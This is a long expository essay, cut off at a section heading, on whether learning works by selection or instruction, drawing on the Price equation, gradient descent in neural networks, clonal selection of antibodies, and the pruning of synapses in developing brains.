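# Selectionist theories of learning and whether gradient descent is selection

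## Selection, instruction and gradient descent: the terms of the comparison

Selectionist theories of learning hold that an individual organism learns by sorting among existing variants. Many variants, together called the repertoire, arise before or apart from the experience that then preserves or strengthens some of them. Immunologists have proposed such theories about antibody-producing cells, neuroscientists about synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) and groups of neurons, linguists about candidate grammars, and psychologists about pieces of behavior. Most of these theories take Darwin's natural selection as their model, but the process they describe happens within one lifetime.

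People who train artificial neural networks, the systems behind current AI, also often describe training as "selecting for" certain behavior. Some draw conclusions from this about the resulting system, for instance that it will pursue high scores. But an ordinary training run begins and ends with one network, so it may be modifying a single thing many times rather than selecting anything. Whether this counts as selection depends partly on what selection is, and biologists have used the word in more than one sense.

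### Selection and instruction

Someone facing a locked door can try the keys on a ring until one turns, or have a locksmith cut a new key to fit the lock. Either way the person ends up with a key that fits, so one cannot tell from the key alone which method was used. Trying the keys on the ring is selection, because they already had their shapes and the lock affected only which one the person kept. Cutting a new key is what biologists call instruction, because the shape of the lock determined the shape of the key. Instruction in this technical sense requires no teacher.

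Finding a key by selection requires a set that already contains the right one, but the only information needed from the lock is whether each key opens it. Instruction doesn't require such a set, but it needs some way for the details of the lock to shape the key. This contrast became standard in immunology, where clonal selection theory replaced the idea that a foreign molecule molds the antibody that binds it.

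Some cases are harder to classify. In a technique called impressioning, a locksmith puts a blank key in the lock, twists it, looks for the faint marks left by the pins, files at those marks and repeats. The key takes shape gradually, over many trials, but the lock determines where each cut goes. An unskilled person might instead file a copy of the key at random, test it, and go back to the old key whenever the copy worked less well. That person is selecting between two variants in each round, even though only one key survives. So neither gradual change nor a single surviving object is enough to tell selection from instruction. The difference is whether the lock determined each change or only affected whether it was kept.

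### Natural selection and the Price equation

In natural selection, members of a population differ from one another, and some of the differences affect how many offspring a member leaves. Offspring resemble their parents, so the traits of the more successful members make up a larger share of the next generation. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, observes that short summaries like this one usually list three or four conditions, chiefly variation, heredity and differences in fitness.

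*The Nature and Units of Social Selection* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006) uses moths to illustrate selection. Predators eat fewer of the moths that match their background, so dark moths became more common where pollution had darkened the trees. The population could grow paler again once smokeless zones allowed the trees to lighten. The proportions of dark and pale moths can change in this way without any individual moth changing color.

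George Price gave this idea a general mathematical form. Price had left an engineering job at IBM at the age of 44 to work on evolutionary genetics, as Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, recounts. The short paper *Selection and Covariance* (1970) applied to genes what Price described as a new mathematical treatment of selection in general. The fuller equation, in the form now common, is:

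mean(w) × Δmean(z) = cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The trait z can be anything measurable, and its value can differ between variants in the population. A variant's fitness, w, is its contribution to the later population relative to its numbers in the earlier one, and mean(w) is the average fitness. Δmean(z) is the change in the average trait from the earlier population to the later one. The selection term, cov(w, z), measures how closely fitness and trait vary together. It is the population average of each variant's deviation from average fitness multiplied by its deviation from the average trait. Δz, without the mean, is the average trait of a variant's descendants minus the variant's own trait. E is an average over the earlier population, so the transmission term, E(wΔz), averages these differences with more weight on fitter variants.

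In a simple example, three equally common variants have traits 1, 2 and 3 and fitnesses 1, 1 and 4. The average trait and average fitness are both 2. Multiplying each variant's trait and fitness deviations from these averages gives 1, 0 and 2, so the covariance is 1. If descendants have exactly the traits of their ancestors, the transmission term is zero and the equation becomes 2 × Δmean(z) = 1, so the average trait rises from 2 to 2.5. Counting descendants gives the same answer. The later population has one member with trait 1 and one with trait 2 for every four with trait 3, so its average trait is (1 + 2 + 12) / 6 = 2.5.

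If the descendants of the fittest variant come out at 2.25 instead of 3, Δz for that variant is −0.75. The transmission term is then 4 × (−0.75) / 3 = −1, which cancels the covariance. The average stays at 2, even though selection is as strong as before, because the change in the variants themselves offsets its effect.

The equation is not limited to organisms. Price (1970) gave the example of a course that students are more likely to pass if they have a higher IQ. If nobody's IQ changes during the course, the covariance alone accounts for the difference between the average IQ of the students who enter and that of the students who finish. If IQs do change, the fuller equation applies. A college that saw the average rise would have to follow individual students to tell whether the course had improved them or had merely lost the weaker ones.

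The transmission term in the Price equation is much broader than instruction. In the derivation in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012), it covers all change not due to selection, whatever the cause. That includes mutation and changes that the environment imposes directly, which *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function* (Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands, 2012) mentions alongside mutation. Because random copying errors count as transmission along with instructed changes, a large transmission term does not by itself establish that the environment specified anything.

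In a 2011 book, Nowak and Highfield dismissed the equation as the equivalent of a tautology, and van Veelen and colleagues likened it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that the way to win is to score one more goal than the opponent. Frank accepts the word "tautology" but rejects the complaint. He argues that the equation is an identity, true of any two populations once someone has specified which later members derive from which earlier ones, and that much of statistics consists of identities that are useful because they bring out a relation. That defense seems right, but since the equation cannot fail, the fact that it fits a process is no evidence that the process resembles Darwin's. The equation also doesn't help anyone decide what the population is and what descends from what, which must be settled before it can be applied.

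### Price's selection and Maynard Smith's units of evolution

Price also tried to settle what the word "selection" should cover, in an essay that appeared only in 1995, two decades after his death. The essay separates two concepts. The older is picking a subset out of a set by some standard of preference, as a cook picks the ripe tomatoes from a box. In Darwin's concept, offspring are new entities rather than a subset of their parents, and no intelligent agent does the picking. Price wanted a definition wide enough for both. He defined selection as producing from one set a second set that corresponds to it member by member, with the amounts of the members changing in a non-random relation to some property they have. The correspondence can be very loose. A later member may consist of the same material as the earlier one, derive from it, contain a copy of it, or have some other close relation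 to it.

Fernando and colleagues illustrate the definition with beakers of solution, some dark and concentrated, others pale. If a later set contains less of the pale liquid and more of the dark, there has been selection for concentration, even though no beaker has reproduced. Price told a friend that his equation covers both biological evolution and choosing a radio station by turning a dial. The examples in his essay include crystals, pottery, business firms and trial-and-error learning, which he called "simply learning by selection" in a passage that Frank quotes. If this definition is the standard, a selectionist theory of learning is easy to support.

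The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith set a much stricter one. A unit of evolution, as Fernando and colleagues present the definition, must meet three conditions:

- It multiplies. One entity makes two, two make four, and the copies can make further copies. Mules and sterile worker ants are alive but do not meet this condition.
- It has heredity. There must be several kinds of entity, and each kind must produce its own kind. Fire spreads by multiplying but does not accumulate adaptations, because it lacks inheritance of this sort.
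- It varies, meaning that heredity is not perfectly exact and new kinds can appear.

If some of the inherited traits also affect survival or the number of offspring, natural selection can act on a population of such units.

A process can easily meet Price's definition of selection but not Maynard Smith's, because Price's concerns amounts and Maynard Smith's concerns how those amounts come to change. For example, students who complete a course are not copies of the students who began it, and a dark solution can increase because someone adds more, without producing offspring. In both cases, the change in amount covaries positively with a trait, without multiplication or inheritance. Many proposals about the brain are similar, because a connection between neurons can grow stronger without producing another connection like itself.

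Strengthening can come close to multiplication, though. *Evolvable Neuronal Paths* describes a model in which reward strengthens or weakens whole paths through a network of neurons, and a mutant path is a short detour from its parent. The paths vary and pass on their features, but they do not build separate copies of themselves out of new material. The paper concludes that they qualify as units of evolution only if multiplicative growth is enough without such copying.

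The choice between the two standards matters because they differ in what a process can achieve. In the numerical example above, sorting cannot raise the average trait above 3, the highest value in the original stock. Hodgson and Knudsen make the general point that each round of subset selection reduces variation until one kind or none is left, so new variants have to come from something else. Imperfect copying produces new variants with each round, so a population of reproducing entities can in principle continue indefinitely and reach traits that no founder had.

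How much this matters depends on the number of possible answers. If the ring has ten keys, sorting is fine. At the opposite extreme, Fernando and colleagues note that there are about 10^130 possible proteins 100 amino acids long, far too many for any real stock to include more than a tiny fraction. Copying with mutation works much better in such large spaces. In simulations of RNA, a simpler chain molecule, a population of about 10,000 molecules typically reaches its target within some hundred generations. A selectionist theory of learning without copying therefore needs a very large repertoire, another source of new variants, or a problem small enough for the stock at hand.

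One more formula recurs in this literature. The replicator equation gives the rate at which each variant's share of the population, q, changes:

rate of change of q = q × (w − mean(w))

A variant's share grows when its fitness is above average, and grows faster if the share is already large. At the start of the example, the share of the variant with fitness 4 grows at a rate of 1/3 × (4 − 2) = 2/3, and each of the other shares shrinks at a rate of 1/3.

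Given the fitnesses, one can run this equation forward indefinitely because it tracks each type's share of the population. The Price equation gives only the new average, which is not enough to calculate the next one. After one round, the population in the example has an average trait of 2.5, as does a population that is half 2s and half 3s. With the same fitnesses as before, the next average is about 2.83 for the example population and 2.8 for the other. Fernando and colleagues consider this a deficiency of the Price equation, whereas Frank attributes it to missing information about the particular problem, which any method would need.

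Despite its name, the replicator equation does not require replicators either. Its version for separate generations has the same form as Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising the probabilities of hypotheses given evidence. The probability of a hypothesis corresponds to a type's share of the population, and how well the hypothesis predicted the evidence corresponds to fitness. Bayesian updating therefore follows the equation even though hypotheses do not reproduce.

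### A neural network and one step of gradient descent

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, called weights. Its inputs are numbers, such as the brightness of each point in an image or codes for pieces of text. Each unit in the network multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple operation and passes the outcome to the next layer of units, until the last layer gives an output. The weights usually start at random values, which make the output useless, and training consists of changing them.

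To do that, the people who train a network need a measure of how badly it is doing. The loss is a single number that is high when the outputs are far from the desired ones and low when they are close. Gradient descent then repeats one step:

new θ = θ − η × ∇L(θ)

The symbol θ stands for the list of weights and L for the loss. The gradient, ∇L, is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly while the others stayed the same. The minus sign makes the step go downhill, and the learning rate, η, is a small number that scales the step. Each step moves all the weights a little way in the direction in which a tiny change would reduce the loss fastest.

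A network with one weight is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose it multiplies its input by θ, the input is 2, the desired output is 6, and the loss is the square of the error. With θ = 1, the output is 2, the error is −4 and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss is −16, so with a learning rate of 0.05 the step adds 0.8 to the weight. The output becomes 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. Further steps bring θ closer to 3, where the loss is zero. Large language models have billions of weights, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes all the slopes together. Training programs normally estimate the slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step, which is why the usual method is called stochastic gradient descent.

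Gradient descent differs from hill-climbing, a simpler search method that chooses between alternatives without needing replicators. Fernando and colleagues describe hill-climbing as a robot on a mountainside that tries a nearby spot and stays there only if it is higher. Like the unskilled person filing keys at random, the robot tries a variant and keeps it only if it is better. A gradient descent step calculates the slope at the current weights and adjusts them accordingly, without producing an alternative to test. This looks more like the locksmith filing at the marks.

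That resemblance may not be decisive. A network contains many units that start with different random weights, and training strengthens the influence of some more than others, so a single network could contain a repertoire. The mathematics also leaves room for dispute. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) derives gradient steps from the Price equation as the limiting case of a population whose members get ever closer to their average. In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) argues that stochastic gradient descent with a particular kind of added noise faithfully simulates Darwinian evolution.

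## How the immune system selects antibodies

Antibodies are proteins in the blood that stick to foreign molecules, called antigens, and mark bacteria, viruses and toxins for destruction. An antibody fits its antigen closely, and animals can make antibodies that fit even substances neither they nor their ancestors ever encountered. Karl Landsteiner's experiments with synthetic chemicals in the 1920s gave strong evidence of this.

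In 1897 Paul Ehrlich proposed the earliest theory of how the body makes antibodies. In his theory, cells carry "side-chains" for taking up nutrients, and some toxins resemble nutrients closely enough to bind to one. The cell then makes more of that side-chain and releases the surplus as antibody. Soderqvist (1994) recounts in *Darwinian Overtones* that immunologists came to think it impossible that nutrition needed a different side-chain for every antibody. Cziko (1995) adds in *The Immune System* that a finite set of genes cannot hold a separate plan for each of an unlimited number of antibodies.

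### The template theory

In 1930 Breinl and Haurowitz proposed that the antigen itself determines the antibody's shape. Linus Pauling worked out the most advanced version of this theory in 1940. In his version, a cell makes a protein chain with no particular target, and the chain folds around an antigen molecule and keeps the matching shape afterward. All antibodies could then have the same amino acid sequence and differ only in how they fold. This process is instruction and requires no existing repertoire of antibodies, so Landsteiner's synthetic chemicals posed no difficulty for the theory.

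If every antibody molecule has to form on a template, it is hard to explain why production speeds up as the templates run out. Animals go on making an antibody long after the antigen has disappeared. A second injection of the same antigen also produces far more antibody than the first, and antibodies from late in a response bind better than early ones.

These facts were awkward for the template theory, but they didn't refute it. Lederberg (*Genes and Antibodies*, 1959) pointed out that under either kind of theory, cells might multiply and persist after the antigen had gone. An instructed cell could pass what it had acquired to its descendants, so immune memory alone cannot show that the antibody existed before the antigen arrived.

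### From selected molecules to selected cells

The Danish immunologist Niels Jerne rejected templates altogether in *The Natural-Selection Theory of Antibody Formation* (1955). He supposed that the blood already contains a few antibody molecules against every antigen to which the animal can respond. In his theory, the antigen merely carries the matching antibodies into cells, which then make more of the same kind. The theory needed a random process to produce the initial variety, a way to remove antibodies that fit the body's own molecules, and a way to favor the best fits. Jerne estimated that a million different binding sites would be enough. A milliliter of blood contains about 10^17 molecules of the relevant proteins, which allows an average of 100 billion copies of each kind.

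The weak point of Jerne's theory was that it required a protein to enter a cell and cause it to make copies of that protein. Molecular biologists were concluding that cells build proteins from instructions in nucleic acids, and never the reverse. James Watson reportedly told Jerne that the idea stank. The Australian virologist Macfarlane Burnet found the theory attractive "though obviously wrong", and objected that such copying had no known precedent.

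In 1957 Burnet and the American immunologist David Talmage independently proposed that antigens select cells rather than molecules. In Burnet's version, each lymphocyte, a type of white blood cell, can make one kind of antibody and carries a matching receptor on its surface. When an antigen binds to the receptor, the cell divides, and its descendants release the antibody. Darden and Cain (1989), in *Selection Type Theories*, note that the cell now varied, interacted with the antigen and reproduced. In Jerne's theory the antigen selected a molecule, and a cell that had not made that molecule then had to copy it. Because Burnet placed the receptor on a cell, ordinary cell division could do the copying.

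### Clonal selection step by step

Burnet named the theory clonal selection, a clone being all the descendants of one cell. Later work filled in the details, and in the account that Cziko gives, the process runs as follows:

1. As a B lymphocyte (the kind that makes antibodies) develops, it assembles its receptor genes from inherited fragments, which it joins in a random combination with random pieces of DNA added at the ends. The fragments can yield more than 100 million different antibodies, far more than the number of human genes.
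2. Each cell ends up with one type of receptor, which has the same binding site as the antibody it may later release.
3. Immature cells whose receptors bind the body's own molecules die. Lederberg proposed this in 1959. Burnet (1960) accepted Jerne's comparison of the stock that remains to a "purged xenotypic dictionary", a dictionary of foreign shapes only.
4. An antigen enters the body and binds to the cells whose receptors fit it. The fit need not be exact, and an antigen has many sites to which a receptor could attach, so a large random stock will almost certainly contain some cells that bind.
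5. Those cells divide. Some of their descendants stop dividing and become plasma cells, which produce large amounts of free antibody.
6. In the dividing clones, the receptor genes mutate at a very high rate. The mutations are blind, and cells that happen to bind the antigen more tightly multiply more than the others. Immunologists call the resulting improvement affinity maturation.
7. Some cells of the successful clones stay in circulation, so the response to a second infection is faster.

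Steps 1 to 5 can't produce a better antibody than the best one in the original stock. Hypermutation, the rapid mutation in step 6, removes that limit by making new variants of the selected lymphocytes, which the antigen then selects among again. Lymphocytes therefore meet all of Maynard Smith's conditions for units of evolution.

Too much mutation would destroy the genes that selection had favored. Lederberg illustrated a workable rate with a clone in which one daughter chromosome mutates in every ten cell divisions. After ten generations the clone has about 1,000 members. Around 600 still have the original gene, and the other 400 or so carry about 100 new versions among them. This rate produces many variants while most of the clone still makes the antibody that worked.

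### The experiments that decided the matter

Gus Nossal, a young researcher at Burnet's institute, told Burnet that he couldn't prove the theory but might disprove it by finding a single cell that made two antibodies at once. Nossal and the visiting geneticist Joshua Lederberg immunized rats against two strains of *Salmonella* bacteria and isolated single cells from the lymph nodes. They then added the two strains to each cell, one after the other. Antibodies against a strain attach to its flagella, the whip-like tails the bacteria swim with, and stop the bacteria from moving. *Antibody Production by Single Cells* (Nossal and Lederberg, 1958) reported that each antibody-producing cell stopped only one of the two strains.

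The Walter and Eliza Hall Institute, where they did the work, now presents this as the proof of Burnet's theory. But at the time, Lederberg wrote that nobody could yet choose between the two kinds of theory. Melvin Cohn and Edwin Lennox had convincing evidence that some cells in rabbits immunized against two viruses made two antibodies. Lederberg suspected that the timing of the injections explained the difference. The experiment also did not rule out the template theory, because a cell might make only one antibody if only one antigen had instructed it.

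Folding experiments were stronger evidence against the idea that the antigen gives an antibody its shape. If that idea were right, an antibody that had lost its shape would need the antigen to recover it. Edgar Haber unfolded fragments of a rabbit antibody and found that they recovered much of their binding without antigen present. Whitney and Tanford (1965), in *Recovery of Specific Activity after Complete Unfolding and Reduction*, confirmed this with a different antibody, which binds a small chemical group called dinitrophenyl, and added controls that Haber had not run. They unfolded the fragments in a strong solution of guanidine hydrochloride and broke the disulfide bonds, which are sulfur links that help hold the folds in place. Then they let the protein refold on its own.

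The protein that stayed in solution regained between 14 and 24 percent of its original binding activity. After accounting for protein lost during the procedure, the total recovery was about 8 percent. This is far more than chance would produce. If the disulfide bonds had re-formed at random, only one molecule in 1,575 would have returned to its original form, even on the more generous assumption. The most informative control used fragments of ordinary antibody protein with no affinity for dinitrophenyl. These fragments refolded in a solution with a hundred molecules of the target chemical for every molecule of protein, which gave them ample opportunity to be molded by it, but they acquired no detectable binding.

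The antigen had some effect on fragments that already had the right specificity. When they refolded in its presence, the soluble protein regained 34 percent of its activity, compared with 20 percent without it. Whitney and Tanford had expected an improvement, because the antigen should favor better pairings of the fragment's two chains. So the antigen could help reassemble a binding site, but it could not create one in a protein with the wrong sequence.

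This ruled out Pauling's mechanism, though in principle an antigen might still dictate the amino acid sequence. The chemist Fred Karush had already argued that antigens, being miscellaneous chemicals, could hardly carry instructions for a sequence, and had concluded that all antibodies must have the same one. Lederberg replied in 1959 that if the sequences turned out to differ, the same argument could count against instruction. The refolding experiments were strong evidence that the sequences differ. According to Soderqvist, a symposium at Cold Spring Harbor in June 1967 settled the status of clonal selection.

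Biology Pages' *Clonal Selection* describes a 1969 experiment by Ada and Byrt that provides further evidence that the committed cells exist beforehand. They exposed spleen cells to a bacterial protein radioactive enough to damage any cell that bound it. The cells then barely responded to that protein but responded normally to a similar one from another strain. The same protein without the radioactivity did not have this effect.

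Biologists still did not know how a limited number of genes could supply so many antibodies. In 1976 Susumu Tonegawa and Nobumichi Hozumi cut up DNA from mouse embryos and from an antibody-producing mouse tumor, and located the stretches that code for two parts of an antibody chain. The stretches were on separate pieces in the embryo but on a single piece in the tumor, so the genes had rearranged during development. The debate between selection and instruction was already settled by then, but the finding answered the old objection to Ehrlich by showing that animals inherit gene fragments and a way of shuffling them, and so do not need a separate gene for each antibody.

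### Jerne's step from antibodies to learning

Jerne thought the result might apply to the brain. In a 1967 essay, "Antibodies and learning: selection versus instruction", Jerne claimed that wherever biologists had met something that resembled learning, they had first proposed an instructive theory and later replaced it with a selective one. Cziko's *From Providence Through Instruction to Selection* (1995) quotes the passage, which lists four cases:

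- People thought that species adapted through changes that individuals acquired, until Darwin explained adaptation by natural selection.
- Bacteria seemed to become resistant to a harmful agent by adjusting to it. Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück showed that the agent spares bacteria that are already resistant.
- Some bacteria make an enzyme only when they encounter the substance it acts on, which appeared to shape the enzyme. Jacques Monod and colleagues found that it switches on a gene the bacteria already have.
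- Antibodies were the latest case.

Jerne then asked whether learning in the nervous system might also be selective, adding that "perhaps learning is not learning either".

This argument is weak. Jerne chose the four cases in hindsight and included no examples of instruction that held up. The cases also differ from one another. Resistant bacteria multiply at the expense of others, but switching on an enzyme gene involves no competing variants and gives no gene more descendants. The cases share only the fact that something relevant existed before the environment acted. The neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux, whom Cziko also quotes, suggested that instructive theories come first because they need one step where selection needs two. If so, that explains why scientists think of instructive theories first, but it gives no reason to expect selection to be right about the brain.

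Jerne had put the point more philosophically a year earlier. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates raises the puzzle that people can't search for what they don't know, since they wouldn't know what to look for, and concludes that learning is recollection of what was already there. Jerne took Kierkegaard's summary of this and replaced "the truth" with "the capability to synthesize an antibody". The substitution works for the first response to an antigen but less well for later ones. An animal starts with some antibodies and a means of improving them, so after hypermutation it can make antibodies that no cell in its body was making when the antigen arrived.

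The biggest obstacle to extending the argument to the brain is that neurons have no comparable way to pass on their connections. A lymphocyte's receptor depends on genes, which the cell's descendants inherit when it divides. A neuron's connections depend on its location, growth and history, and no gene records them. Mature neurons rarely divide, and if one did, its daughters would not inherit its wiring. Connections in the brain could therefore undergo selection in Price's sense without anything like affinity maturation.

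Darden and Cain ran into this difficulty when they tried to describe natural selection, clonal selection and Gerald Edelman's theory of the brain with a single scheme. Edelman had worked on the structure of antibodies before turning to neuroscience. To include his theory, Darden and Cain had to widen the step of reproduction to "reproduction or amplification or reinforcement". They suggested that theories without reproduction might be called theories of "election" instead, a word they took from Lederberg.

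Jerne continued to look for parallels, and in *The Generative Grammar of the Immune System* (1984) he compared antibodies with sentences. For the brain, though, immunology is more useful as a guide to the evidence that a selective theory needs. Ada and Byrt could remove the cells that matched an antigen before any response to it had begun. A neuroscientist would similarly have to find that the variants existed before the experience that is supposed to select them.

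## Selective stabilization of synapses in the developing brain

In 1973 Jean-Pierre Changeux, Philippe Courrège and Antoine Danchin proposed that experience shapes the brain by selection, with synapses as the variants. A neuron sends signals along a fiber called an axon, whose branches form synapses with other neurons or muscle. According to the theory, the young nervous system grows more synapses than the adult keeps, and electrical activity determines which of them survive.

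Changeux wanted an alternative to the view that experience merely confirms connections the genes have already laid out. In an autobiographical essay on BrainFacts, he attributes that view to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who studied how early vision affects the brain. He also thought there were too few genes to specify the wiring. Cziko, in *Brain Evolution and Development*, puts the number of synapses in the human neocortex, the brain's outer layer, at about 10^15, whereas the human genome has about 3.5 billion base pairs of DNA. Mice and humans have similar numbers of genes, yet *Synaptic Epigenesis and the Evolution of Higher Brain Functions* (Changeux, 2012) puts the number of neurons at 40 million in mice and 50 to 100 billion in humans. So the genes can't specify every connection individually. But this doesn't favor selection in particular, because a few general growth rules can also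 build a large network, and the environment might direct that growth.

### Labile, stable and degenerate synapses

In the 1973 model, every synapse is in one of three states. A labile synapse carries signals but may still disappear, while a stable synapse carries signals and persists. A degenerate synapse has withered and carries nothing. The model allows three transitions:

- A labile synapse can become stable.
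- A labile synapse can degenerate.
- A stable synapse can become labile again, which exposes it to elimination.

Nothing leads out of the degenerate state, so a lost connection can return only if the axon grows a new one.

The fate of a labile synapse depends on the total activity that reaches the receiving cell during a limited period, so signals arriving through other synapses can affect it. Genes set the limits within which activity selects synapses. Changeux calls these limits the genetic envelope, which includes the types of cell, the connections that can form and the periods in which they are labile.

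Some of this activity does not depend on experience. Changeux (1980) notes in *Communications cellulaires* that chick embryos start moving in the egg after three and a half days because neurons in the spinal cord fire spontaneously. Sensory signals take over later. Early sorting of synapses could therefore improve the wiring before the animal has learned anything about its surroundings.

Fernando and colleagues point out that the theory describes one long period of growth followed by one long period of pruning. This is selection in Price's sense, but the surviving synapses do not produce a new generation. Adult brains also form and lose synapses, so there may be many rounds of growth and pruning, and they think it is reasonable to ask whether these rounds count as generations. But to meet Maynard Smith's definition, a new synapse would also have to inherit its features from a successful older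 one.

### Surplus nerve endings in muscle

The junction between nerve and muscle is the simplest place to test the theory. Each fiber of a typical adult skeletal muscle has one nerve ending, but Redfern showed in 1970 that it has three to five at birth. In rats, the extra endings disappear while the animal is learning to walk. Pierre Benoit and Changeux cut the tendons of newborn rats to stop the muscles from working normally, and in other experiments they blocked the nerve's activity. In both cases the extra endings persisted. Changeux suggested that nerve endings compete to take up a limited supply of some substance they need from the muscle.

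These experiments are good evidence that a surplus exists beforehand and that removing it requires activity, but weaker evidence that activity determines which ending survives. Silencing the whole nerve stops the competition, but it doesn't show whether the more active ending would have survived.

Whole neurons also die in large numbers. In the part of the chick's spinal cord that controls the limbs, about 40 percent of the motor neurons, or 16,000 cells, die between the fifth and tenth days of incubation, after their axons have reached the muscles. Paralyzing the embryo with curare from the sixth to the ninth day saved many of them. In the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, large neurons called Purkinje cells lose connections as the animal matures. When a rat is a few days old, each Purkinje cell receives three to five axons called climbing fibers, but in the adult it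 receives only one. Changeux acknowledged in 1980 that nobody had yet shown that activity caused the Purkinje cells to lose the extra axons.

### The same behavior from different wiring

Changeux, Courrège and Danchin also derived what they called the variability theorem. The same input can stabilize different sets of connections in different individuals, and the resulting networks can still produce the same output for each input. For example, suppose three neurons reach one muscle fiber and all fire on the same command. The fiber will contract on that command whichever connection survives.

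Genetically identical animals differ in their wiring. Cziko describes cloned water fleas that have the same number of neurons but differ in their number of synapses and pattern of branching. In 28 locusts from an inbred colony, Pearson and Goodman found that the axon of one particular neuron ended in the third thoracic ganglion in nine animals, in the first abdominal ganglion in 16, and farther back in three. (Ganglia are clusters of neurons along the insect's body.) Changeux describes a fish, *Poecilia formosa*, that reproduces by cloning. Its motor neurons branch differently in identical individuals and even on the two sides of one fish, yet all the fish swim in the same way.

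*Raising the Connectome* describes a classification of the synaptic connections in the adult roundworm *C. elegans*, in which 43 percent vary greatly between individuals, 43 percent are stable from hatching, and only 14 percent change in a consistent way during development, as new connections grow and superfluous ones are lost. This supports the premise that wiring varies, but it does not show that selection produced the working network, because random errors in building the network could also leave differences that have no effect on behavior. The general prediction that different structures will do the same job, which biologists call degeneracy, therefore needs separate evidence.

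### Counting synapses

If pruning is widespread, the number of synapses should rise during development and then fall. Cragg estimated that the average neuron in the visual cortex of cats goes from a few hundred synapses to more than 12,000 between the tenth and thirty-fifth days after birth, and then loses 20 to 30 percent of them. The loss is substantial, but the neuron still ends up with many times the number it had on day ten.

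In 1986 Pasko Rakic and colleagues measured synapse density in several areas of the rhesus monkey's cortex. In all of them it peaked between two and four months of age and then dropped sharply. Many selectionists took this as strong support for their view. In *The neural basis of cognitive development*, Quartz and Sejnowski (1997) replied with the same group's larger study of the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning. Density there peaked at about two months but did not begin to fall until puberty, and then declined gradually until about age 20. Brain volume may also increase while density stays constant, which would raise the total number of synapses.

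The human evidence was even more limited. Quartz and Sejnowski note that the only published synapse counts outside the visual cortex came from 21 brains, none of them from children between one and five or between eight and 15. The available samples showed no significant difference between ages one and eight.

Later data fit the selectionist theory better. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*, a more recent restatement of Changeux's theory, reports that the total number of synapses in the human cortex peaks within the first three years of life and then declines steadily until around puberty. Refinement continues well beyond puberty.

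Even so, the timing does not match learning very well. By the same account, children's vocabulary expands rapidly at about 18 months, and they use complete sentences of four or five words at around age four. Much of this learning happens while the total number of synapses is still rising or has only begun to fall. Rats, as Changeux observes, lose few synapses after the peak, but they still learn. A falling total therefore can't be necessary for learning in general. A rising total wouldn't rule out selection either, since many synapses could be disappearing while even more appear.

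### Growth directed by activity

Quartz and Sejnowski defend neural constructivism, the view that neural activity driven by the environment directs the growth of new circuits, so the brain doesn't need to start with all the circuits it will later use. They contrast this view with Changeux and Stanislas Dehaene's statement that activity "does not create novel connections" but helps to eliminate existing ones.

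Much of the evidence for selective stabilization concerns the visual cortex, where inputs from the two eyes overlap at first and later separate into alternating zones. In the standard selectionist account, each axon begins with too many branches and loses the ones in the wrong places. Antonini and Stryker traced individual axons in cats, found some pruning but also a lot of growth, and concluded that development involves both. During the first week of separation, the median number of branch points per axon rose from 34.5 to 96, and total branch length rose from about 7,500 to 12,800 micrometers.

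Depriving one eye of normal vision is a better test of what activity does. If activity only preserves existing branches, the axons serving the deprived eye should shrink. Friedlander and colleagues found instead that one class of these axons had failed to grow, while those serving the other eye had grown faster and farther than usual. When Herrmann and Shatz blocked activity even earlier, incoming axons produced hardly any branches in the layer of cortex where they normally connect.

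Activity can also increase the number of synapses in adults. Black and colleagues taught rats difficult movements and found 25 percent more synapses on their Purkinje cells. Rats that exercised on easy tasks grew more capillaries but not significantly more synapses, so learning rather than exertion seems to have caused the increase in synapses.

Dale Purves, Leonard White and David Riddle had raised a similar challenge in a 1996 article on whether neural development is Darwinian. Raevsky, Alexandrov and colleagues trace the idea it criticized to Wilhelm Roux in the 1880s and later to Santiago Ramón y Cajal, who thought that growing nerve fibers compete for space and nutrition. Purves had earlier drawn attention to pruning. In *Elimination of synapses in the developing nervous system* (1980), he and Jeff Lichtman suggested that a fall in the number of axons reaching each target cell might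 be a general feature of development. By 1985 they were also stressing that axons in the same systems become more complex as they mature. The observations are compatible, because a cell can lose most of the axons that contact it while the remaining ones add branches.

Changeux answers the constructivists by citing the experiments that blocked activity. If activity builds connections, blocking it should leave fewer of them, but in muscle and several other systems more remain. This reply is strong for those systems but doesn't work for the cat's visual cortex. Quartz and Sejnowski cite two studies there in which closing both eyes, or cutting off their input, reduced the number of synapses per neuron by about 30 percent. Each side relies on tissues where activity has the effect that side predicts.

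One of the experiments in Changeux's lectures also fits the selectionist account poorly. Fibers in a fast muscle of the chick's back normally have a single synapse each, while those in a neighboring slow muscle have several. Toutant and colleagues stimulated embryos' spinal cords with a slow, steady rhythm like the one that drives the slow muscle. The fast muscle then developed 1.8 times as many clusters of the receptors that mark synaptic sites. The pattern of activity seems to have changed how many sites formed, rather than selecting among existing ones.

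Selectionists can accept that the brain grows a great deal after birth. *A Connectomic Hypothesis* describes successive waves of growth and selection, with about half of the adult's 10^15 synapses forming after birth, at roughly a million per second. The question for selectionism is whether activity determines where new branches grow or only which of them last. Studies that compare different animals at different ages can't easily separate these possibilities, because misplaced branches might appear and vanish between samples. On present evidence, selection explains the loss of surplus nerve endings in muscle well, while the cortex probably combines pruning with growth that activity helps to direct.

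Recent work on mice adds a complication by distinguishing synapses by their molecular makeup. According to *Experience modifies the synaptome architecture in the developing and adult mouse brain*, genetic programs establish the distribution of synapse types, and neural activity influences several levels of those programs. Experience may therefore affect both a synapse's molecular makeup and its survival. In the Price equation, a change within a surviving synapse belongs to the transmission term.

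Computer models show that stabilization and pruning can produce a useful network. *Multilevel development of cognitive abilities in an artificial neural network* presents a model that recognizes handwritten digits after some of its synapses become strong and others become weak enough to count as eliminated. This does not establish how far real brains depend on the same process.

### Pre-representations

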